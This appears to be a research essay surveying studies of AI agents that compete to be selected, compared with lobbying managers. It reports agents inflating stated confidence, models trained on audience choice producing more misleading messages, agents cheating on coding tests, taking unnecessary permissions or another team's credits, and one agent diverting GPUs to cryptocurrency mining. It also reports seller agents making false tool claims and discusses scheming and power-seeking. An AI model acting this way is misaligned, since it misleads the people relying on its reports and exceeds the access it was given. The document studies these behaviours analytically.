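| Payoff | Average distance between report and belief | Eligible agents that crossed | Queries with the same selection as under honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit and accuracy score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Benefit cancelled | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Benefit cancelled, with a charge for displacing others | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

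Both repairs worked well, and the simpler one came closer to the honest selection. The charge helps more when agents make mistakes. In replays with random errors in the payoff calculations, reports changed the selection in 11.2% of cases with the charge and 18.6% without it.

However, an agent with the tool only had to find the largest number in a list. Zhou and colleagues did not test the repairs on unaided agents, which would have to recognise that honesty was now their best strategy. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran second-price auctions, where bidding one's true value is always best, and all four of their main models bid too low on average. More capable models already bid close to their true values. In a related task in which agents ranked schools, presenting the rules with a short explanation of why honesty was safe cut errors from 4.2% to 0.2%.

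*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) reports a more encouraging result: agents reported their preferences honestly much more often than human subjects did under comparable rules. But one procedure under which honesty is always the best strategy did not consistently produce more honest reports than another under which dishonesty is sometimes better. An operator who adopts either repair would be wise to also explain it to the agents.

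### The operator has to know the benefit

An operator can easily cancel a benefit it announced. If the prompt promises an agent a reward of 1 for being selected, the operator can deduct 1. To do the same for a manager, headquarters would have to estimate the manager's private benefits, and the manager has a strong incentive to mislead it.

The operator has two further advantages. Boutilier notes that an expert who expects to lose by taking part may refuse, so the decision maker may have to pay her enough to stay. An agent with no other employer cannot refuse. The operator can also check the candidates it rejected, at least where answers are verifiable, whereas a firm seldom learns what a rejected factory would have earned. The repairs of Zhou and colleagues include random audits of both selected and unselected agents.

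To reduce auditing, the operator can check only a tenth of the candidates, but it then has to multiply the payments that depend on those checks by ten to keep the average right. On the web task, this raises the variance of agents' payments to about 15 times its level under full auditing. The guarantee of honesty assumes that agents do not mind this risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a rule that is proper for risk-neutral agents need not be proper for risk-averse ones.

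Even a small error in the deduction can lead agents to misstate their confidence by a larger amount. Suppose selection is really worth 1.05 and the operator deducts 1. Winning then leaves an agent 0.05 better off, so without the charge for displacement it gains from any exaggeration up to √0.05, or about 0.22, that wins it a place. With the charge, at the weight of 0.63, an agent just below the second place gains only from exaggerations up to about 0.07. If selection is worth only 0.95, winning leaves an agent 0.05 worse off, and agents just above the cutoff do better by understating their confidence.

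In replays with a 5% error in the deduction, the selection matched the one honest reports would have produced on 46.5% of queries with the charge and about 15% without it. Both figures were 100% when the deduction was exact. These results probably overstate the practical harm, since a program found every profitable misreport and swapping first and second place counted as a failure. Still, a firm's estimate of a manager's private benefits is unlikely to come within 5% of the truth. Boutilier shows that a decision maker who is unsure of the expert's benefits cannot guarantee honesty and can only limit what the expert gains by lying. If the decision maker knows each benefit to within a range of width δ, that gain is at most 2δ.

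An operator who rewards AI agents for being selected could usually avoid the problem by not offering the reward. The deduction is most useful when selection brings a benefit that the operator can measure but not avoid, such as a larger quota of future queries. If the agents belong to outside companies that earn money from the traffic, the operator has to guess the benefit, much as headquarters does, and Zhou and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantee.

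### A motive that came with the prompt

Zhou and colleagues told their agents what to maximise. A manager who inflates a forecast to get a larger division works against the firm, whereas these agents arguably followed instructions. The experiment therefore shows that an announced payoff can stand in for a private benefit, the B of the signal-jamming model, but not that agents have a B of their own. No eligible agent crossed the cutoff in the neutral condition, which is slight evidence that they don't, though an agent has little reason to exaggerate if it doesn't know that anything depends on its answer.

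Part of the 0.218 shift may be a response to the prompt's tone rather than to the payoff. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tone alone can raise stated confidence, and talk of winning a place may do the same. Tone cannot easily explain the results with the payoff tool, because those prompts had the same structure throughout, and the distance between report and belief still fell from 0.325 to 0.007 when the payoffs changed.

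Arghal and colleagues rule out honest overconfidence more directly. In the simpler version of their game, they told the model whether its chance of success was 15% or 85%, and it claimed the higher figure on 56% of the hard tasks. With other wordings of the prompt, the rate reached 86%. But they also called the agent "strategic" in the prompt and explained that a strategic agent's signal need not match the truth, which comes close to giving it permission to lie.

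The game also has a rough counterpart to a career concern. It has two rounds, and a user who catches a failure in the first may not delegate in the second. Where the user was initially willing to trust the agent, false claims became 12 to 16 percentage points more common when the payoff put more weight on the current round than on the next. The model still held back when a failure would not have made the user stop trusting it. Telling an agent about a later round can evidently restrain it somewhat, even though it has no career.

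A separate question is whether agents respond to anything that nobody has announced. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies, to learn which each model preferred. They then promised these outcomes as prizes for good essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Work done for a preferred outcome beat work done for a less preferred one in 51.2% of comparisons, indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a direct appeal to try harder won 76.8% of its comparisons. This fits the view that the agents in the confidence experiments treated the payoff as an instruction. But none of the prizes was something for the agent itself, such as compute or selection, and writing well is a different task from overstating confidence.

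Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) give some reason for caution in *AI Revealed Preferences*, where they made 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out their choice. The models tended to avoid long stretches of tedious work and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain some of these preferences. If an agent prefers some tasks to others, being selected has a value for the agent that the operator never announced and so cannot deduct exactly. Near a cutoff, even a small value could lead the agent to overstate its confidence for a task it likes or understate it for one it would rather avoid. Nobody has yet tested whether a model would misstate its confidence for that reason.

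## Models trained on being chosen

In the confidence experiments, the prompt told the agents what being selected was worth. Even without such a prompt, training could give a model a reason to lobby if a developer trains it on the outputs that an audience picks. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models this way with simulated customers, voters and social media users, and checked whether the models became less truthful as they became more popular.

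### Training on the audience's choice

El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, 20 simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read two competing versions, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. The simulated readers did not see the original description, biography or article, so they could not check the messages against it.

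El and Zou trained models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning keeps only the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and trains the model to reproduce both. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each member of the audience thought. El and Zou then had the trained models compete against the untrained originals on new items, and used GPT-4o to check the messages against the source material.

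In the table, a win rate of 50% means no gain. The last three columns give the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other two arenas).

| Arena and model | Win rate, rejection fine-tuning | Win rate, text feedback | Misleading, untrained | Misleading, rejection fine-tuning | Misleading, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
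| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Misleading content increased in five of the six rows, despite instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention that material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also increased, from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen.

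The pattern did not hold for Llama on social media, where training made its posts more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches were a partial exception because misrepresentation rose by about half while sales hardly changed.

The increases are small in absolute terms. For Qwen's sales pitches, the larger increase is about five more misleading pitches among 1,024 products. False claims also explain little of the models' success. At best, a false claim turns an even contest into a certain win, so one more false pitch in every hundred adds at most half a percentage point to the win rate. False claims therefore account for less than 0.2 points of the roughly 6-point gain for Llama's sales pitches, and at most 1.6 points of the 7.5-point gain for Qwen's posts. Most of the gain must have come from persuasion that GPT-4o did not flag, so a developer could probably penalise false claims and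 keep most of the gain.

The gain also appeared with human participants, not just simulated customers. They chose Llama's pitches from after text feedback training over those from before it 56.2% of the time.

### How selection builds a habit

Suppose a model invents a product detail in a share p of its drafts, simply because its drafts vary. It writes two drafts for each product. If only one of them contains an invented detail, that draft wins with probability w. The share of winning drafts with an invented detail is then

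p² + 2p(1 − p)w = p + p(1 − p)(2w − 1)

The first term on the left covers pairs in which both drafts contain an invention, and the second covers pairs in which only one does and that draft wins. If p is 2% and w is 0.6, about 2.4% of the winners contain an invention. A model that learns to imitate the winners will then invent details in about 2.4% of its drafts. After five such rounds the share would be 4.9%, assuming perfect imitation. El and Zou trained for a single round.

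Each round of training adjusts the weights so that the words of the winning pitch become more likely in similar contexts. The model needs no information about the contest for this to happen, and the agent that wrote the pitch gets nothing for winning. Similarly, a firm that keeps whichever sales script sells best may end up with a pushy one, even though a script, unlike a manager, has no career to advance.

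The formula also allows for Llama's exception. If w is below 0.5, the audience prefers drafts without inventions, and training makes inventions rarer. Llama's posts initially contained disinformation almost five times as often as Qwen's, and perhaps its errors were the kind that put readers off.

In the signal-jamming model, a manager stops lobbying when another hour isn't worth the effort. An AI model's trained habit of lobbying has no such stopping point, because the AI model doesn't weigh whether more lobbying is worth it. Training can keep strengthening the habit as long as more lobbying wins more contests.

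### A habit, an aim or an appetite

Training of this kind might teach a model a habit, such as reliably writing a vivid pitch when given a product description. It might instead teach the model to aim at being selected, which would lead it to adapt its methods to whoever is choosing. Or it might teach the model to aim more generally at gaining resources, with selection as one way to get them.

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly distinguishes three kinds of AI: those that seek selection or something close to it, such as reward; "schemers", which want selection for what it lets them do later; and those with a patchwork of narrower motivations. All three can behave almost identically in training, because all three do well there.

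A model with a habit of inventing details and a model that aims to be selected should behave differently when circumstances change. If a model trained to sell learns that the next customer will check every claim, it would still invent details out of habit, but it would leave them out if it aimed to be selected. If it gets a task with no audience and some spare compute, only the general aim of being selected would give it a reason to take more compute than the task needs.

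El and Zou ran neither test. Their results carry over to new products and human readers, so the models did not just memorise winning pitches, but either a habit or an aim of being selected could produce this result. A habit is enough to explain everything in the table. The experiment provides no evidence about whether the models have a general aim of gaining resources, because they never had the chance to take any.

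Redwood Research gives a reason to expect more extensive training to produce aims. A single aim that applies in every task is reinforced in every task, which may give it an advantage over a set of separate habits. A model can do well in training without thinking that being selected serves some long-term goal, so that thought may never develop. If so, models are more likely to aim at being selected than to seek resources, but this conclusion rests on an argument about what training favours rather than on observation.

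*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes two models that received rewards for cheating on coding tasks where they could use tools, and that also learned to cheat without tools. On one set of tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, the two models cheated 52% and 13% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 6.4% after ordinary coding training. The habit spread beyond the situation in which the models learned it, but only to similar work. What the developers rewarded evidently mattered more than the use of reinforcement learning (training by reward) itself.

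### Why agents might have nothing to lobby for

Someone who doubts that agents will lobby can accept these results but attribute them to a fault in the training that the developer can fix. A firm cannot remove a manager's taste for running a large division, but a developer can change what a model learns to pursue. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), for example, a nine-billion-parameter model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs before training. Training with rewards that depended on the budget made agents better at finishing within it, even for budget sizes not used in training.

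Extra compute is also normally of no use to an agent once its task is over, whereas a manager enjoys the status of a larger division for years. Many models refrain from exaggerating when it would help them, as about half of the eligible agents did in the confidence experiment when accuracy counted.

The usual reply is that an agent may want resources as a means, even if it does not enjoy having them. According to this idea, called instrumental convergence, agents with very different goals would all tend to seek resources because resources help with almost any goal. But Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds that none of the leading defences of the idea establishes a version strong enough to support the fear that AI will seek power and disempower humanity. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* adds that the world determines only which plans are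 possible, and that which of them an AI picks depends on how it makes decisions.

I find the doubter's case strong against private benefits and weaker against habits.

An agent can have a habit of trying to be chosen even if it doesn't keep or enjoy what it wins. A developer can train the habit away only after noticing it, and may be the one rewarding the agent for being chosen.

### Whether agents take more than they need

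Several recent tests looked for resource-seeking that nobody had requested or rewarded. In Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, an agent running on GPT-5.4 fixed software bugs with a budget of 50,000 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The agent failed the task if the budget ran out. It had a tool for requesting more tokens but never used it in over 5,000 turns. When Ramp made the agent choose at the limit whether to extend its own budget, it did so 97% of the time when extending was the default and 79% when the wording was neutral.

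Stopping meant abandoning a task that the agent had instructions to finish, so these choices are weak evidence of a preference for larger budgets. The complete lack of requests is also ambiguous, because models from several families never mentioned the budget in over 14,000 messages and may have ignored it. Ramp also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies need outside control of AI spending.

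In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models a total of 2,800 system administration tasks in which extra access or resources would be useful but unnecessary. An AI judge flagged power-seeking of any kind in 1.8% of the tasks and resource acquisition in 0.9%. After a correction based on human judgments, individual models' rates of any power-seeking ranged from 0 to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate. It often started on later tasks without instructions, and Azarm and colleagues attributed some of this to hallucination. The judge caught every run in which they had told a model to seek power, so the low rates are probably not due to an insensitive test. However, the tasks were short, and the judge ignored unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice.

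Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, offered ten models a shortcut alongside an official procedure. In one task, an agent could cover a budget shortfall by taking credits from another team without approval. The models took shortcuts in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Blocking the official procedure raised the number of runs with shortcuts from 4 to 37 in 210.

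One of their comparisons comes close to directly testing for private benefits. The rules permitted the shortcut in two versions of the tasks, but it helped in only one. Models took it in about 8% of runs when it helped and about 0.5% when it did not. A manager who enjoys a large budget would accept free credits in both cases. Some of the shortcuts involved shutdown controls or hidden notes rather than resources, but the result suggests that these agents took shortcuts mainly to complete the task.

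Results for permissions look less reassuring. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a choice of six tools, three with narrow permissions and three with broad ones, any of which could do the job. Six models used a broad tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of cases. The rates were highest for Qwen (64.9%) and Llama (55.9%), the two models that El and Zou trained, though here neither had been trained on audiences. But an agent that picked tools at random would start with a broad one half the time, so these two models may be indifferent to permissions. GPT-5.2 had a much lower rate, and it mostly used broad tools after narrow ones had failed with temporary errors, which again looks like an effort to finish the task.

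Agents might also overspend through poor judgement. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well five leading agents could estimate their remaining budget at each step of a task and warn when they were unlikely to finish. Strong agents were not necessarily good at this, and the correlation between the two abilities was only about 0.35. If an agent overspends because it misjudges its budget, an operator could easily mistake this for a wish to hold on to resources.

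*Let It Flow* (2025) reports the most striking case of an agent taking resources. During training, the agent diverted GPUs to cryptocurrency mining, which its task neither asked for nor required. The developers call this an instrumental side effect of reinforcement learning, but they do not show that the agent had any use for the money or that mining improved its reward. The case shows that an agent can take resources unprompted, but its motive remains unknown.

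Results from one model count against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily builds up a general aim of gaining power or resources. If it did, signs of that aim should become more common as training goes on. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 stages of the model on 76 questions about topics such as evading shutdown, self-copying and deception. Power-seeking reasoning appeared in 25% of answers at first and 38% after training on preferred answers. It peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning and then fell to 12%. The test measured what the model wrote, not what it did, and at the peak the two AI models judging the answers agreed on only 55% of them.

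### How selection differs from a career

A manager with career concerns lobbies because she expects to gain from it later, whereas a trained model may lobby because similar text was chosen during training. Selection changes the weights over many episodes, and every later agent that runs on those weights inherits the result, so no individual agent has to care about its own future. This is enough to predict that agents' reports will favour giving resources to the agents that wrote them. If a developer trained a model on the compute requests that an allocator approved, its requests could become more persuasive than the projects deserved, even if the model had no use for compute.

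Training models on being chosen does not support the prediction that weak competitors lobby hardest. Managers of declining divisions lobby because they fear the loss, but an agent with a weak project has nothing to fear. It would write with the same learned slant as an agent with a strong project.

Career concerns also restrain managers from exaggerating. Selection restrains a model only if whoever chooses the winners can detect exaggeration. In El and Zou's study, the audience chose the winners but could not detect it. GPT-4o could compare the messages with the sources, but its checks did not affect which messages won. If flagged messages had lost automatically, the same training would have made false claims rarer.

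A manager may stop lobbying as soon as it stops benefiting them. A model that learned a habit in training keeps it after the reward is gone, because its weights don't change until someone trains it again. In the confidence experiment, agents had a tool that compared payoffs, and cancelling the benefit of being selected made them honest. Cancelling it would have no effect on an agent that exaggerates out of habit.

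## Tool sellers that rewrite their listings for AI buyers

AI agents can inflate their claims even if nobody trains them to win or promises them a payoff. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) observed this in a market for software tools. An AI agent that needs data often calls a tool offered by an outside company, and it chooses the tool by reading short descriptions. If the companies let agents write those descriptions, one AI is lobbying another. The buyer allocates its calls, the sellers compete for them, and each listing is a report that the seller can manipulate.

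### A market with known answers

Tang and colleagues searched the Apify store, which sells data-collection tools, for "amazon" and "instagram" and took ten popular tools for each term. The vendors of the ten Amazon tools all advertise Amazon data, but the tools do different things. Two collect product details, others collect search results, bestseller lists or reviews, and one is a database of sellers' contact details.

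Buyers asked for one of twelve facts, such as the price or bestseller rank, about one of thirty Amazon products. The Instagram questions covered accounts in the same way, so each platform had 360 questions. Before opening the market, Tang and colleagues ran every tool on every product and account and recorded the results. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of the questions and the runner-up 83%, while four tools could answer none. A buyer that picked Amazon tools at random would get an answer 28% of the time, compared with 98% for a buyer that always picked the best tool for each question.

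The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 5 and Codex running on GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, a buyer saw ten tool descriptions of at most 300 characters, in random order and under code names. All tools cost the same, and the buyer had no information about vendors or past sales and no memory of earlier questions.

Each tool also had a seller agent. In every round, the seller saw the vendor's original description, the inputs that the tool accepts and one real record of its output. It also saw all the current listings and how often the buyer had chosen each tool in the previous round. The seller's prompt set the objective "to be selected more often in the next round" and did not mention honesty or exaggeration. The seller could rewrite its description or keep it. The first round used the vendors' own text, and the sellers then had nineteen opportunities to rewrite.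 All ten sellers in a market ran on the same model. Five seller models, two buyers and two platforms made 20 markets.

An AI judge noted which of the twelve facts the seller promised in each description. Tang and colleagues call a claim unsupported if the fact is missing from the output record the seller had seen, and overclaimed if the tool returns the fact for fewer than half of the products or accounts. Unsupported claims measure honesty, because the seller had contrary evidence, while overclaimed ones measure accuracy. The honesty measure is imperfect, since a single record can lack a fact that the tool usually returns.

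### Four mild cases and one collapse

Over time, sellers in all 20 markets promised more facts in their listings, and every seller model promised some new facts that the tools could not provide. The table shows the Amazon results, averaged over the last five rounds. Each range spans the results for the two buyers.

| Who wrote the listings | Unsupported claims per listing | Questions answered | Best tool's share of choices |
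|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors (first round) | 0.5 | 87–89% | about 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | 91–92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5–0.7 | 83–93% | 49% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 89–94% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.6 | 87–90% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.1–4.9 | 29–31% | 11% |

Under the first four models, the sellers mostly added facts from their own output record, although none removed the unsupported claims already in the vendors' text. Buyers did better than before in eleven of these sixteen markets and never much worse. A list of named facts helps a buyer more than a promise of complete data, so this lobbying was partly useful.

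The best tool still lost at least ten percentage points of its share in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform. In the mild cases, nearly all of that lost share went to other capable tools. Small differences in wording seem to decide which of several tools of similar quality gets chosen, and their effect varies by buyer. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the Amazon listings, Claude Code chose the best tool 90% of the time and Codex only 8%.

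With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half of what the sellers promised did not appear in the records they had seen. Sellers also copied the best-selling listings, until in one round six Amazon tools opened with the same sentence. The buyers then chose the first tool in the list for 61–79% of the questions. Because the order was random, this was close to choosing at random, and success fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

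The database of sellers' contact details shows how the incentive worked. It could not answer any questions, and nobody chose it while its listing was accurate. In the fourth round, its Gemini seller began presenting it as a product tool, and buyers then chose it up to 53 times in a round. The seller twice returned to an accurate description, and both times sales stopped until it copied the product tools again. With the same buyer, the other four seller models ended the run with no sales and with listings that still described a seller database. Claude Opus 5 even wrote in its listing that the tool covered sellers, not products.

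A division manager in that position would have strong reasons to exaggerate, and the signal-jamming model predicts that every competitor will. Four of the five AI models had the same incentive and information as Gemini 3.8 Flash but mostly did not exaggerate. The reason is unclear. Tang and colleagues ran each model inside its developer's agent software, so the software may explain some of the difference. The seller agents also had no memory of earlier rounds, which may have kept some from learning which claims sold best.

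### Why the weak tools gained

The theory of division managers predicts that weak divisions get too much capital, and here the weak tools gained at the expense of the best one. In the last rounds of the Gemini markets, the four weakest tools won between a quarter and two fifths of the choices, after winning none with the vendors' descriptions. But the cause is different. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the chief executive knowingly overfunds the weak division to keep its manager. The tool buyers chose weak tools because they could no longer tell the tools apart. They had no reason to placate the sellers, who could not threaten to leave.

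An equal split among ten tools would give each 10%, so when the best tool's share was 11%, its quality had almost stopped mattering. The four weak tools' combined share approached the 40% that an equal split would give them but did not exceed it, so the buyers never came to favour them. They gained because they had started from zero and choices were spreading out evenly.

The two causes need different remedies. Scharfstein and Stein's chief executive has the information and needs a larger stake in the firm, whereas the tool buyers already wanted the best tool and needed information to identify it.

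Sellers of the weak tools also had the most to gain from exaggerating, because an accurate listing won them nothing. This resembles the prediction that weak divisions lobby hardest, but neither fear of decline nor spare time explains it here.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the receiver cannot check it. Tang and colleagues use this theory to explain the collapse. Sellers of good and bad tools all want the sale, so they will all make any claim that attracts buyers. The claims then carry no information, and a seller earns nothing extra for having a better tool.

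In the signal-jamming model, the report always equals the true quality plus some lobbying. Suppose one tool returns 11 of the 12 facts, another returns 3, and each seller exaggerates by 1, so the sellers list 12 and 4. A buyer who expects this subtracts 1 from each and gets the true numbers. The sellers stop at 1 because lobbying has a cost, which means k is above zero.

With cheap talk, k is zero and a seller can claim anything. Both sellers promise 12 facts, but one tool delivers 11 and the other delivers 3. The average exaggeration is 5, so a buyer who subtracts 5 from each claim expects 7 facts from each tool. That estimate is right on average, but the buyer still has to guess which tool is better. A coordinator has the same problem when agents all state near-certainty to win a place.

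Cheap talk can be informative when the sender and the receiver want some of the same things. If a failed call cost the seller money, the seller of the contacts database would want an accurate listing, to discourage buyers from sending it product questions. In this market, a sale counted whether or not the tool did what the buyer needed. An operator who rewards its own agents for being chosen could avoid part of the problem by counting only the choices that led to a good result, at least where it can verify the result.

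The theory predicts more exaggeration than most of these markets showed. Sixteen of the 20 did not collapse, although nothing in their rules prevented it. Tang and colleagues point out that only the sellers' restraint protected buyers in those markets.

### One sentence about accuracy

Tang and colleagues then ran the Amazon market for ten more rounds, with Claude Code as the buyer, and added one sentence to the instruction telling sellers to describe only what their tools actually returned. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, this raised the buyer's success from 41% to 94% and cut unsupported claims from 3.9 to 0.8 per listing. A different wording, which stressed that the seller's revenue depended entirely on being chosen, lowered success to 30%. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the seller, neither change had much effect. These are single runs, but the effect on Gemini is far larger than the differences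 between repeated runs with the original instruction.

The sellers' objective came from the prompt, and a second sentence in the same prompt could limit it. This has no close parallel among human managers. Headquarters can ask a manager for an honest forecast, but the request does not remove the manager's private benefits or career concerns. The sellers' exaggeration looks like a loose reading of an instruction, much like the inflated confidence of agents that had learned how much being selected was worth.

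Whether the sentence helps in practice depends on who writes the prompt. An operator whose own agents compete for its compute can easily add it to every prompt. In an open market, each vendor writes the prompt for its own selling agent and profits from leaving the sentence out. Such an instruction also doesn't always work. Tang and colleagues cite *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), in which merchant agents under pressure to match their rivals' listings claimed features that their products lacked, even when told to be honest. *Paying for Honesty* therefore lets exaggeration lower a merchant's star rating, and leaves the merchant to work out the connection from its falling reputation.

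### Showing what the tools really return

As a remedy, Tang and colleagues propose that the platform publish its own records. A platform can see tools running, so it could show which facts each tool has actually returned next to the tool's description. Sellers of good tools would then have proof of what their tools return, and buyers could take the lack of such a record into account when judging a tool.

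This is a strong form of the prediction that allocators discount reports that can be manipulated and rely more on independent records. Headquarters had to commit to discounting those reports, but a platform with nearly complete records wouldn't need to, because a seller's description would add so little that buyers could ignore it.

The records can also be cheap. Tang and colleagues ran tools 600 times to build theirs, for a total of $8.94. They did not test whether showing buyers the records would have prevented the collapse, but it probably would have, since the buyers chose well when the descriptions were informative. The remedy is much harder to apply where nobody can verify the product in advance, as with a research proposal.

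*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) offers some evidence on the format of such records. Small OpenAI models chose between two tools, one of which had a numerical limit too low for the task, such as three recipients for an email that had to reach 120. When the inadequate tool's listing included praise, GPT-5.4-nano picked the capable tool 49% of the time if both tools' limits appeared in running text and 75% if they appeared in separate fields. Without the praise, it picked the capable tool 84% of the time with running text and 88% with fields, so the fields helped mainly by making praise less effective. Wang assumed that the fields were accurate, and a registry would still have to verify them.

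Customer ratings are a poor substitute because sellers can manipulate them too, at least in the open registries where AI agents now rate one another. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined registries that follow a standard called ERC-8004. Anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate the agent, without proving that they ever dealt with it. According to *AgentValve* (2026), more than 98% of the feedback records on three blockchains contain neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. *Anduin* (2026) puts the cost of manipulating the median reputation in active agent marketplaces at $0.0027.

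A platform could also make false claims costly instead of checking every claim. The simulated market in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) lets a seller back a claim with a stake, called a truth warrant. A buyer who receives lower quality than advertised can pay a fee to challenge the warrant. The buyer earns a reward if the claim was false and loses the fee if it was true. In the small model, this again raises k, but only for sellers whose claims are false.

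### Whether AI allocators are easier to sway than people

The buyers in the Gemini markets made terrible choices, but this doesn't show that they were gullible. A person choosing from ten nearly identical descriptions, with no memory of earlier purchases, could hardly have done better. A test of whether AI allocators are easier to sway than people would need options that differ, or irrelevant details that vary, and preferably people who face the same choice.

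*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared how 17 models and 30 people chose between the same pairs of products from a test version of an online shop. Some products carried an extra line describing them as, for instance, a bestseller or an expert's top pick. The line raised the chance of choosing the product by 9.9 percentage points for people, 37 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

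Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are much more susceptible than people, which is true of the average response across all the details they varied. But the extra line moved nine of the 17 models less than it moved people. Those nine include o3 and GPT-5 Mini, as well as weaker models such as GPT-4.1 Nano, which ignored the line because it nearly always took the first product. Models and people differed most in their response to customer ratings. A higher rating moved o4-mini by 81 points and people by 5, but a buyer with little other information may be right to follow ratings. Some of the extra lines also contained real information, such as a two-for-one offer.

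When Cherep and colleagues gave both products the same rating and price, the extra line had a larger effect on most models, up to 62 points for GPT-4o. They have no human figures for that case. Differences in taste among 30 people also dilute any average effect, whereas one model's preferences stay more or less the same each time it is asked.

Praise also sways AI buyers. Wang added uncheckable phrases, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", to one of two otherwise equivalent listings. Four kinds of praise together raised how often GPT-5.4-nano chose that tool from 53% to 96%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 47% to 90%. A verifiable specification did no better than a single superlative. Praise never led either model to choose a tool that did not cover the required country or language, but when the limit was numerical, it raised how often nano chose an inadequate tool from 16% to 51%.

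Each seller has a reason to add praise to its listing whatever the others do, but once they all add it, their shares are equal again. Wang describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike lobbying managers, AI sellers waste almost no effort on adding praise.

A persuasive line can win most choices between near-equal options even when the buyer's preference for it is weak. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) raised the price of the product with the persuasive line until the AI shopper chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the lines each won at least 95% of choices, but the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. An AI allocator may likewise choose the praised option nearly every time when the options are otherwise equal, but drop it when an alternative is even slightly better.

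The order of a list can matter as much as its content. When two listings were identical, Wang's two models chose the first one about 72 percentage points more often than the second. This does no harm when the tools are identical, but it explains why the buyers in the Gemini markets fell back on list position. People also prefer the top of a list. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had 13 models choose from 48 songs and compared the results with an earlier experiment on people. List position influenced people much more than it influenced most of the models, perhaps because people tire of reading long lists.

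Popularity had the opposite pattern. On average, seeing how many others had recommended each song moved the models' choices further from their independent judgment than it moved people's. People's rankings also drifted back towards the songs they would have liked anyway, but the models' rankings did not reliably do so. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The comparison is rough, because the models read lyrics and the people listened to different songs. Still, it suggests that a platform should be careful about which records it publishes. Sellers do not write their sales figures, but those figures partly reflect earlier persuasion, and AI buyers may give them too much weight.

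People are also vulnerable to persuasion when the persuader can hold a conversation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an e-book with the help of an AI that promoted sponsored titles. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that, across the two experiments with 2,012 participants, active persuasion led substantially more people to choose sponsored books than placing those books in ordinary search results did. A human allocator who discusses proposals with the agents that wrote them may therefore be easier to sway than one who reads a list.

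Sellers can also win over AI buyers by responding quickly. In Bansal, Hua and colleagues' *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI assistants ordered meals or hired contractors from AI businesses in a simulated market. Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60–100% of the time. Third offers rarely won. Taking the first offer is sensible if it is good enough and waiting has drawbacks, but it lets a fast seller beat a better one. Bansal and colleagues had no human buyers for comparison.

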